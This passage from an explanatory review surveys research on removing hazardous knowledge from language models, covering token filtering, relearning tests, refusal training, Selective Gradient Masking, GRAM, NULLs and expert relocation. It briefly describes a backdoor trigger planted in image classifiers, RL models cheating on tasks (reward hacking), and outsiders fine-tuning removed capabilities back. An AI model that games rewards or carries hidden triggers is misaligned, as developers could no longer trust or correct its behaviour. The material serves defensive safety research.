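Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to regain medical capability, measured as a share of pre-training compute. A larger slowdown before fine-tuning therefore does not imply that a model is harder to retrain. The share fell fastest for RMU, so the filters compared more favourably with it as models grew.

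Glarou and Jaggi repeated the placeholder treatment on medicine as a comparison for their own method. Based on Rathi and Radford's ratios, models given this treatment should need almost nine times as many relearning tokens as models trained with document filtering. In the replication, they needed 1.26 times as many at 113 million parameters, about 1.5 times at 224 and 521 million, and 2.16 times at 1.03 billion. The largest model regained the ordinary model's loss on medical papers after only about 230,000 tokens.

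Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the document filters. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to remove 99% of medical documents, even though more than half of what it removed would not be medical. The original study chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which in the replication would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training text. The stricter document filter is harder for token filtering to outperform. The replication also used models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters and a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Token filtering's advantage grew with model size in both studies, so the larger figure could be right for larger models, but this isn't settled.

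The replication's results for biology are also less clear. In its largest model, token filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 3.04 for medical questions and 1.01 for biology questions. Both increases were more than twice those from document filtering, and the biology increase was again about a third of the medical one. On this measure, token filtering removed more of both subjects instead of sparing biology. Unlike the sweep at 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's comparison did not match the two filters on how much medicine they removed, so it doesn't refute the original finding. It does suggest that how well token filtering preserves biology depends on where a developer sets the threshold.

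One result in the replication favours token filtering. The loss on medical papers recovered much more slowly with Glarou and Jaggi's gradient-ascent method than with token filtering. But when they continued fine-tuning for much longer, the token-filtered models ended with about the same loss on answers to medical questions as the gradient-ascent models. The answers are probably the better guide, since the loss on papers partly reflects the papers' style.

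### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Removing a subject might make a model harder to control. A model that knows no medicine might fail to recognise a medical question, and then a developer could not easily train it to decline. Earlier work gives some support for this, since models that had seen less toxic text were worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. The placeholder model refused health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing everyday instructions notably more often. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the ordinary model. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused everyday instructions almost as often as health questions.

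They explain this as they do their probe results, by arguing that the placeholder model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. That distinction doesn't help with toxic text, because most of its words also appear in harmless sentences. This may also explain why document filtering did poorly, since it leaves many medical words in the pages it keeps, which makes familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart.

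The researchers tested the explanation with further probes on 61-million-parameter models. Token-filtered models were much worse than the ordinary model at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers, as one would expect if all of medicine were equally unfamiliar to them. A developer therefore could not easily train such a model to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

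Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found the opposite relation between knowledge and refusal. They kept the hazardous biology in existing models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and continued training them with a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. In one experiment, they varied the share of correct answers in this fine-tuning from 30% to 100%. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. With ordinary refusal training, a model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, compared with 33 under their method.

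The two findings can both be right, because the refusal tasks differ. Harmless and hazardous virology share most of their vocabulary, so a model can't use unfamiliar words to decide which questions to refuse. In the filtering study, the models only had to distinguish health questions from everyday instructions, and the researchers had removed medical instructions from the everyday set. They did not report how often the models refused biology questions, where a model that treats unfamiliar words as a warning would be most likely to make mistakes. The marker method also assumes that outsiders never get the weights, so it does not protect a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

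### When the labels are wrong

To measure how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random. If the classifier is right about a share $a$ of tokens and each label then flips with probability $r$, a label ends up right when the classifier was right and the label stayed, or when the classifier was wrong and the label flipped. The error rate is therefore

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - (1-a)\,r.$$

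The best classifier had an accuracy $a$ of 0.89, so its error rate without label flipping was 11%. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, the slowdown on medical text dropped sharply as the labelling error rate began to rise, then levelled off. Improving accuracy therefore helps most when the labels are already good, and a roughly accurate classifier may not be enough. Random label flips differ somewhat from real mistakes because they let through a little text on every medical topic, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same topics repeatedly. It could leave one disease almost untouched while thoroughly removing the rest of medicine.

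A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to withhold every token that looks even slightly medical. This catches more unwanted text but also discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can tolerate losing this harmless text, because it needs less text to learn the remaining subjects. In their experiments with loss masking, lower thresholds brought large enough models closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but performance on everything else also fell. The argument that scale makes up for this is an extrapolation from models of up to 521 million parameters.

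Coarse labels can also be useful. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of its sentence or document. A classifier trained on these labels still learned to pick out individual medical tokens, and its filter was only slightly worse, though the gap widened as models grew. They also trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on labels from a much weaker 13-million-parameter one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one on single tokens but less accurate on whole documents. These results matter for subjects more difficult than medicine, where good labels may not exist.

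Starting late is a more serious mistake. When the researchers trained without any filter for the first 40% of the run and then began masking, the filter was about ten times less effective. The model had already learned medicine, and loss masking could not erase it. They also see an advantage in this, because if most of the benefit comes early, a developer could train one filtered model for the public and then teach the missing subject to a copy for trusted users, without starting again. Anyone else with the weights, the text and enough computing power could do the same, though the researchers expect it to be expensive for an outsider.

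### A broad subject and small models

Medicine is a convenient test case because it is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, which suits a method that selects words by topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Even for knowledge, topic is only a rough guide to which text makes a model more capable, and that is the text a developer wants to remove. A passage can be about medicine and teach very little, or teach reasoning that is useful in medicine without mentioning it. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, shows how one might select tokens by influence instead. In one of its tests, researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on text that was mostly hazardous biology and estimated how much each token had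 helped on the WMDP questions. When they repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. The test did not include a filter based on topic, so it doesn't show how much better selecting by influence would be than selecting by topic.

Model size is the other large uncertainty, since 1.8 billion parameters is tiny beside a commercial model. Roland and colleagues provide some support for the trend at larger sizes. They found that the gap widened with model size up to 5 billion parameters, but they withheld whole datasets. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend from 8 million to 3 billion parameters when they withheld viral proteins from models that learn from protein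 sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning still restored the lost performance, using about $80 of computing for the largest model.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in its prompt. Document filtering showed the second weakness when *Deep Ignorance* gave its models the missing facts in the prompt. A model trained with placeholders might be worse at using supplied facts, since it has barely learned to read the relevant words. There is a hint of this in the chat models, which repeated medical terms from the questions but almost always misused them. Whether a much larger model would have the same trouble is unknown, but it would be a drawback for a developer who wants the public model to read a medical article for a user.

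## How does gradient masking confine a capability to weights that can be deleted?

Gradient masking trains a model on the unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to a small reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes. This has two advantages over withholding the text that the developer has labelled as unwanted. When a filter misses some unwanted text, what the model learns from it spreads through the whole network, whereas under gradient masking much of that learning seems to end up in the reserved part too. A single training run can also yield versions of the model with and without the capability.

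### Gradient routing

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the general technique in *Gradient routing* (2024). It multiplies some gradients by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the text, so a story about a forest can change one group of weights without changing another. The multiplication happens after the model makes its prediction, so it doesn't affect that prediction.

Their main language experiment used a 28-million-parameter model and short children's stories. The forget data were the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons at the end. When every forest story was labelled, removal by filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Nardo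 (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, reports that when half the stories had labels, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with gradient routing and 0.3 with filtering. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and this increase grew with the amount of text routed.

Deleting the reserved neurons could also do a lot of damage to the model's general performance. In a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so deletion alone was not selective. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web pages and retrained it on two of the hazardous papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original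 value on other hazardous papers but only 0.03 above it on web pages.

### Selective Gradient Masking

A network performs better after losing some of its neurons if it has been trained to work without them. Selective Gradient Masking, which Igor Shilov and colleagues presented in *Beyond Data Filtering* in December 2025, includes this kind of training.

The method starts by reserving part of the network for the forget data. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose units process each token separately. The developer designates a few heads and units in every block for the forget data. In the larger of the two main experiments, these were one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. A designated unit includes the weights leading into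 and out of it. The remaining weights are general, normally including the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers at the start of the network.

The developer also sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently: text confidently labelled as forget data, text confidently labelled as retain data, and everything else.

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
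|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All | Designated only |
| Labelled retain data | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled text | All | All |

The first experiment was meant to remove Spanish and keep English. For each batch of labelled Spanish, the whole network predicted each token. The training program computed a gradient for every weight as usual, but set the gradients of the general weights to zero before the update, so only the designated weights learned from the batch. They could build on whatever the general weights already supplied, such as the plot of a typical children's story.

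For a batch of labelled English, the program sets the designated weights to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the model must predict English without them, as it will after they are deleted. Their units then output nothing and their gradients are zero, so only the general weights learn from the batch.

Ordinary training on an unlabelled batch uses the whole network to make the prediction and updates every weight. Most of this text is harmless, but it includes any Spanish that the labelling missed, and no mask stops that Spanish from updating the general weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero.

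The earlier version of gradient routing masked activations instead of weights, which let more through. Write the output of an MLP as

$$y = W_D h_D + W_G h_G + b,$$

where $h_D$ and $h_G$ are the outputs of the designated and general units, $W_D$ and $W_G$ are the weights leading out of them, and $b$ is a shared constant. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the gradient for $W_G$ is $\delta h_G^{\top}$. The earlier version set the gradient with respect to $h_G$ to zero. This stops the weights leading into the general units from learning, but $W_G$ still learns, because its gradient depends only on $\delta$ and on the value of $h_G$. It also blocks the error signal that would normally travel back through the general units, which distorts the updates in earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients first and only then discards those of the general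 weights, including $W_G$ and $b$.

The difference was large in the Wikipedia experiment described below, where the earlier version ended training with about the same loss that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through.

### Absorption

The case for gradient masking over filtering is that it may also limit what the general weights learn from text that should be forgotten but isn't labelled. *Gradient routing* proposes an effect called absorption, in which labelled text builds features in the designated weights and the model then uses those features to predict related unlabelled text. This reduces its errors on that text, so the general weights have less to learn from it.

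In the same work, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model with only the token "California" labelled, and routed that token to one of the numbers the network passes from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

A toy model gives an idea of how strong the effect could be. Let a designated weight $a$ and a general weight $b$ start near zero, and let the prediction on forget text be $y = a + b$, which should equal 1. The error is $e = 1 - a - b$. All the forget text trains $a$, but only the share $m$ without labels trains $b$. If training moves in small steps,

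$$\frac{da}{dt} = e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = m\,e.$$

Learning stops when $a + b = 1$, which leaves $b = m/(1+m)$. If the labels miss 20% of the text, $b$ ends at 0.17, and only that remains after the developer deletes $a$. With filtering, there would be no designated weight to learn part of the capability, so training on the missed text would eventually raise $b$ to 1.

Depth strengthens the effect. Suppose each route through the network has two weights in a row, so that $y = a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2$. The gradient for $a_1$ is proportional to $a_2$, so a route already strengthened by labelled text also gets larger updates from text the labels missed. If every weight starts at 0.1, the general route ends at about 0.025, compared with 0.17 when each route has one weight. With half the labels missing, it ends at about 0.095 instead of 0.33.

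The designated weights reduce the error, which shrinks every update, and they also take a larger share of each update. *Beyond Data Filtering* looks for this larger share in a model trained on English and Spanish with perfect labels. The researchers gave the model new text in both languages, without masking, and computed the relative gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert / \lVert \theta \rVert$, for each group of weights $\theta$. This measures how large the gradient is relative to the weights. On the designated weights, it was much higher for Spanish than for English. Spanish text also produced a higher value on the designated weights than on the general weights.

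The result for the general weights was less clear. English text produced only slightly larger updates to them than Spanish text did, although one would expect a bigger gap if Spanish taught them almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. The model had also learned from perfectly labelled text, so the measurement shows which weights would learn from Spanish text that the labels missed once the two languages are separate. It is weaker evidence of how that separation forms early in training when many labels are missing.

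In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient masking to confine cheating on tasks to removable parts of a network. Their exploratory experiments did not find as strong a separation in gradient norms between the two sets of weights, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. They use "absorption" only for the second effect, the larger share of each update, and treat the smaller errors as a separate explanation. This distinction matters little to a developer who only wants less Spanish in the general weights, but it makes predicting when the method will work harder.

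The capability might also leak into layers before the designated weights. Nardo argues that nothing in training pushes a model to store a dangerous fact twice if the designated weights already hold it. A commenter on the post replied that gradients passing back through those weights might still train earlier layers to store it. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this for labelled text by keeping the general weights in every layer fixed. It can still happen with dangerous text that the labelling missed, and only measuring what the general weights learn can show how much this matters.

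### Removing Spanish with incomplete labels

For that measurement, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on 466 million tokens of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by a language model. They designated one attention head and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each block for Spanish. Spanish has many tokens that English lacks, so they let data in both languages update the embeddings. Deleting the Spanish weights therefore left the embeddings unchanged. They then moved varying shares of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

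A model can have a high loss on Spanish for a trivial reason, such as giving all Spanish words very low probabilities. To correct for this, the researchers trained one adjustment per vocabulary token after the deletion, using text in both languages. They did the same for the filtered models.

Filtering became much less effective once it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. As that share rose, the model's loss on Spanish fell much more slowly under Selective Gradient Masking, which removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did whenever any Spanish text was missed. With 1% missed, the masked model's loss on Spanish nearly matched that of a model trained only on English. In a wider test that also mislabelled some English, Selective Gradient Masking had its greatest advantage over filtering when the labels identified 40% to 80% of the Spanish.

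But the masked model was worse at English than the filtered one. When labelling missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model's final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. If labels are perfect, filtering removes as much Spanish and harms English less, so there is little reason to use gradient masking if removal is the only goal.

To estimate how much Spanish had reached the general weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and various small amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the masked model. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, the masked model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio

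$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Filtering has a ratio of 1 by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed below 0.02 until more than 40% of the Spanish text was not labelled as Spanish. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

These figures probably understate leakage. The test was run without the vocabulary adjustment to simplify comparisons across model sizes, so some of the high loss on Spanish may be superficial and would have been corrected by the adjustment. Leakage fell as model size increased, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested was still tiny.

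### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which labelled whole articles, so an article on medicine could contain plenty of biology without counting as forget data. The researchers treated 10% of the articles outside the forget data as labelled retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

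They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter withheld only the biology articles, while the strict one also withheld medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of the compute used to train the ordinary model in the comparison. These shares are estimated from four models of different sizes.

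| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so text on those subjects replaced what the filters removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* summarises the masked model's loss on general subjects as a 6% compute penalty, but its detailed comparison gives 5%.

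Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the neighbouring fields than the strict filter did. When the researchers compared checkpoints from throughout training at equal loss on those fields, the masked model always had the higher loss on biology. Still, a developer who wanted a model for doctors might well choose the weak filter, which left only slightly more biology and damaged knowledge of medicine far less. The researchers acknowledge that filtering could look practical on these figures, but they argue that larger models learn more from each example, so the few biology articles or paragraphs that a filter misses would matter more.

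The loss on biology rose across a broad range of tokens, not just on a few very improbable words. Repeating the experiment with articles on warfare as the forget data gave much the same trade-off.

In the relearning test, each model was fine-tuned on equal parts biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the gradient-masked model 92 million each. The whole collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Gradient masking was therefore about seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU, but no more resistant than strict filtering.

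Some of this resistance might come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. To check, the researchers fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general subjects about matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially gone, though most of it took as long to relearn as in a filtered model.

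### Keeping a version with the capability

Developers could give trusted users the model with the designated weights intact, but that model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. This is not surprising, because text labelled as biology could change only the designated weights, and there were few of them.

The researchers got a better full model by designating 256 MLP units instead of 64 and letting biology text train the embeddings and the weights leading out of the MLP units. The full model's figure for biology rose to 70%, but more biology survived the deletion, with a figure of 12% instead of 1%. According to Nardo, if the designated part is too small to hold what the model learns about the subject, training to predict missed text well will push some of that knowledge into the rest of the network.

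### GRAM and separate modules for separate subjects

A developer may want one customer to have virology and another to have cybersecurity. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each restricted subject its own removable part. Every MLP gets several small extra ones beside it, which the paper calls modules. If $x$ is the input to the layer, its output is

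$$\text{core}(x) + \sum_i m_i E_i(x),$$

where the core is the ordinary MLP, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

In GRAM, the core (the general weights) and the virology module make predictions together on virology batches. The module learns from every such batch, while the core learns from only some of them, with a probability the developer chooses. On general text, the core always learns, and the program sometimes also switches on a random module so that the model's general abilities don't depend on which modules are active. Unlike Selective Gradient Masking, GRAM deliberately lets the core learn from some of the labelled forget data.

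This leakage improves the model but weakens the removal. In a test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, the researchers raised the probability from 0 to 1, and the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. They used a probability of 0.3 for most of their tests on stories and 0.5 for real data.

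The real data covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. They included ordinary scientific papers in the general text so that the format of a paper would not count as knowledge of virology. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

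### Comparison with filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt

Filtering needed five training runs to produce five models, one with no restricted subjects and four that each kept one. GRAM produced all five from a single run, and their compute ratios on general, retained and removed text were close to those of the filtered models.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) did about as well. It keeps a trained model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ and input $x$, the output becomes $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are much thinner matrices than $W$. At 800 million parameters, each correction had about a tenth as many numbers as the matrix it modified. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then taught it each restricted subject with a separate LoRA adapter. Removing the adapters restores the filtered model exactly, so removal is guaranteed to be as thorough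 as filtering if the labels are good. GRAM doesn't guarantee this because some of the forget data also trains its general weights.

MaxEnt, the post-hoc method that maximises entropy on forget text, gave a low compute ratio on the restricted subjects, but fine-tuning on half a million tokens mostly undid this. The same fine-tuning affected the other methods much less.

The earlier test on children's stories shows the same pattern. The table gives compute ratios, and the last column shows the result after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each removed topic.

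| Method | General | Retained | Removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA appears to remove more than filtering does here, but it was also worse at general stories, which would make it worse at the removed topics too. GRAM's results are closer to what a developer would want from a substitute for filtering.

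GRAM and LoRA also performed much like filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the results at 2 and 5 billion come from single runs. At 5 billion, GRAM did unusually well on retained virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure. In smaller models, gradients from general text had diluted the modules' updates, so the researchers compensated by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra repetition. They expect that suitable settings would bring the result back in line with filtering.

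### Missing labels and combined modules

The methods differed most clearly when the researchers removed half the labels in a test on 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so half the virology went into the shared weights. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it. After the researchers deleted the modules, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 of the other two.

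This is strong evidence that unlabelled forget text can train the right module. The researchers attribute the result to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. For GRAM to work well here, they also had to make the modules much smaller, at 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP, so a developer could not simply reuse the settings from fully labelled data.

Half the labels were missing at random, which makes the test easier than real use, where a classifier tends to miss the same topics repeatedly. If it labelled papers on influenza but missed those on Ebola, absorption would help only as far as features learned from influenza are useful for Ebola. The California experiment suggests that related topics can share a reserved part, but it does not show how far this extends.

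GRAM was also better than LoRA at combining subjects. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although in that experiment it had never trained with all four active. Using all four LoRA adapters at once worsened predictions in every subject. Because GRAM's modules can be combined, one training run with four of them gives 16 possible models. On children's stories, retained topics stayed separate from removed ones with as many as 20 modules, though the removal became somewhat weaker.

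The researchers could also turn a module partly on. Increasing the weight on the virology module from 0 to 1 steadily raised the compute ratio on virology to about 0.98 and left performance on general text unchanged. Being able to adjust a module this way is convenient for a company that runs its own model. Anyone who gets the complete weights also gets the modules, so a developer who publishes the model has to delete the modules first.

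Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to production models. They have also not worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and that training could move a capability from a module into the general weights or make the general weights rely on the modules. They measure only loss, so their results do not show whether a model without its virology module would give a user less practical help. Both GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking have to start before the model has learned the subject, although Jin and colleagues have since adapted the idea to existing models.

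### Separate neurons for each document

A separate module for each subject is manageable with four subjects, but a publisher may ask a developer to remove a single article. Giving each of millions of articles its own module would make the model enormous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method called NULLs, which avoids this by letting articles share neurons in different combinations. NULLs was developed at the same time as GRAM.

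The NULLs researchers trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the title chose 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool stayed inactive. NULLs does not mask the shared neurons' gradients, so they learn from every article. The researchers argue that a fact found in only one article still ends up mostly in the 100 neurons chosen for that article, because training on other articles interferes with those neurons less often. They say these neurons learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct.

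To unlearn an article, the researchers replaced its neurons with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that other articles also contained. Its results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened the model's knowledge of both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

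They also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, assigning the books their own selection of neurons. With those neurons turned off, the model predicted the books about as well as a model that had never trained on them, and relearned them at about the same speed. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered its ability to predict them within 10 fine-tuning steps. NULLs matched an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% accuracy compared with 55.5%.

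The tests switched neurons off but did not delete them, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Someone who had the weights and knew how the program chose the neurons could switch them on again. The developer could set them to zero permanently, but each neuron in the Wikipedia model serves about 75,000 articles. If each article's neurons were chosen independently, deleting the neurons for 80 articles would remove about 63% of the pool. It would probably also remove most of what the model knew about individual articles.

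## Can gradient masking be applied to a model that is already trained?

Developers can apply gradient masking to an existing model, but masking alone removes little of what the model has already learned. A mask controls which weights new training changes, and by the end of pre-training the unwanted capability is spread through the general weights. Researchers have therefore combined masking with other steps that weaken or overwrite the old weights. In the largest experiment on language models, those other steps account for most of the drop in test scores.

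### Why masking alone is not enough

The toy model of absorption shows why gradient masking is difficult to apply to a trained model. Its designated weight $a$ and general weight $b$ had to add up to 1, and both started near zero. In a trained model, $b$ is already 1. If a developer adds a new weight $a = 0$ and trains only that weight on forget text, the error is zero from the start, so $a$ stays at zero and deleting it changes nothing.

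If the developer first halves $b$, training then raises $a$ to 0.5, and deleting $a$ leaves the prediction at 0.5. The capability is weaker, but only because the developer halved $b$.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in image classifiers. The aim was to repair models trained on corrupted examples when the developer had found only some of those examples. In one test, an attacker had added a small visual mark to some training images and labelled them all as the same class, so the model gave that label to any image with the mark.

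REM adds new neurons to the trained model, then uses NPO to unlearn the known bad examples from the original neurons. This damages the model, so REM trains it on all the data again, including bad examples that nobody has found. During this repair, the known bad examples all pass through the same small set of new neurons, where the corruption should collect. The developer then deletes the new neurons. Schoepf and colleagues explain that the unlearning has to come first because a trained model will otherwise keep using the neurons that already hold the information.

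When the researchers knew half of the bad examples, the mark worked on 99% of corrupted images before unlearning and about 10% afterwards, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Averaged over three kinds of corruption, the repaired models labelled 81% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 65% after NPO alone. The new neurons explain only part of this gain, since replacing the redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data still gave 77%. The researchers did not measure whether fine-tuning could bring the corruption back.

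### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

Jin and colleagues tried a similar approach on large language models in October 2026. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for every token and uses only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

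where $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers the $K$ chosen experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight of them for each token. Experts are convenient for this purpose because a developer can add or delete one without redesigning the network.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer. To choose their starting weights, the researchers count how often the router picks each original expert on hazardous text and on general text, then copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two frequencies. Choosing by hazardous text alone would tend to select experts that the router picks often on all text. The researchers then multiply the weights of the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous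 tokens, but setting their weights to zero would badly damage general ability.

The next stage trains the model on both kinds of text. The attention layers, the embeddings, the output layer and the MLPs that every token uses all stay frozen. The remaining weights follow these rules:

| Text | Experts the model can use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | New experts and routers |
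| General | Original experts only | Original experts and routers |

On general text, the program sets the new experts' router scores to minus infinity so that the router cannot choose them. The original experts therefore process this text alone, as they will after the new experts are deleted.

Once the model is in use, the routers can choose the new experts for any text, so two further losses train the routers to separate hazardous text from general text. One raises the share of router weight given to the new experts on hazardous text and lowers it on general text. The other keeps the new experts' scores on general text below the level at which the router would choose them. The new experts' share rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on biology text, but reached only 35–47% on cybersecurity text.

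None of these rules actively removes hazardous knowledge from the original experts. Jin and colleagues expect it to decay because hazardous text no longer trains those experts, while general text still does. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it trains on other things, here directed at a chosen subject. But the decay may not be large. For biology on Qwen3.5, the original experts trained on only 109 million tokens of general text, with a maximum learning rate of one millionth. That text came from FineWeb-Edu, where Rathi and Radford found medical words in roughly three quarters of the documents, so some of it probably helped maintain related knowledge.

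The word "relocation" also overstates how much knowledge moved. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5, the published settings give the new experts a learning rate of zero, so training on hazardous text changes only the routers. The new experts remain slightly noisy copies of the old ones. Their knowledge comes from copying, and gradient masking only protects the original experts from further training on hazardous text.

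### How much the deletion removed

Deleting the new experts removed some knowledge, but less than the headline results suggest. Jin and colleagues then applied a round of RMU to the remaining experts to remove what was left. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, in per cent, for each step.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
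| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Same RMU on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |

The deletion removed about a third of the first two models' advantage over guessing and a sixth of Gemma 4's. RMU accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

A control experiment in Intern-S2 supports the claim that the new experts matter. Deleting them lowered accuracy to 64.3%, while deleting an equal number of randomly chosen original experts left it almost unchanged at 78.9%. When the model was trained with the gradient mask but without the other two rules, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy to 68.4%. Those two rules, hiding the new experts on general text and adding the routing losses, therefore accounted for the last four points of the drop. Both versions also used copied experts and weakened originals, and the published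 comparisons do not show how much of the drop came from that weakening.

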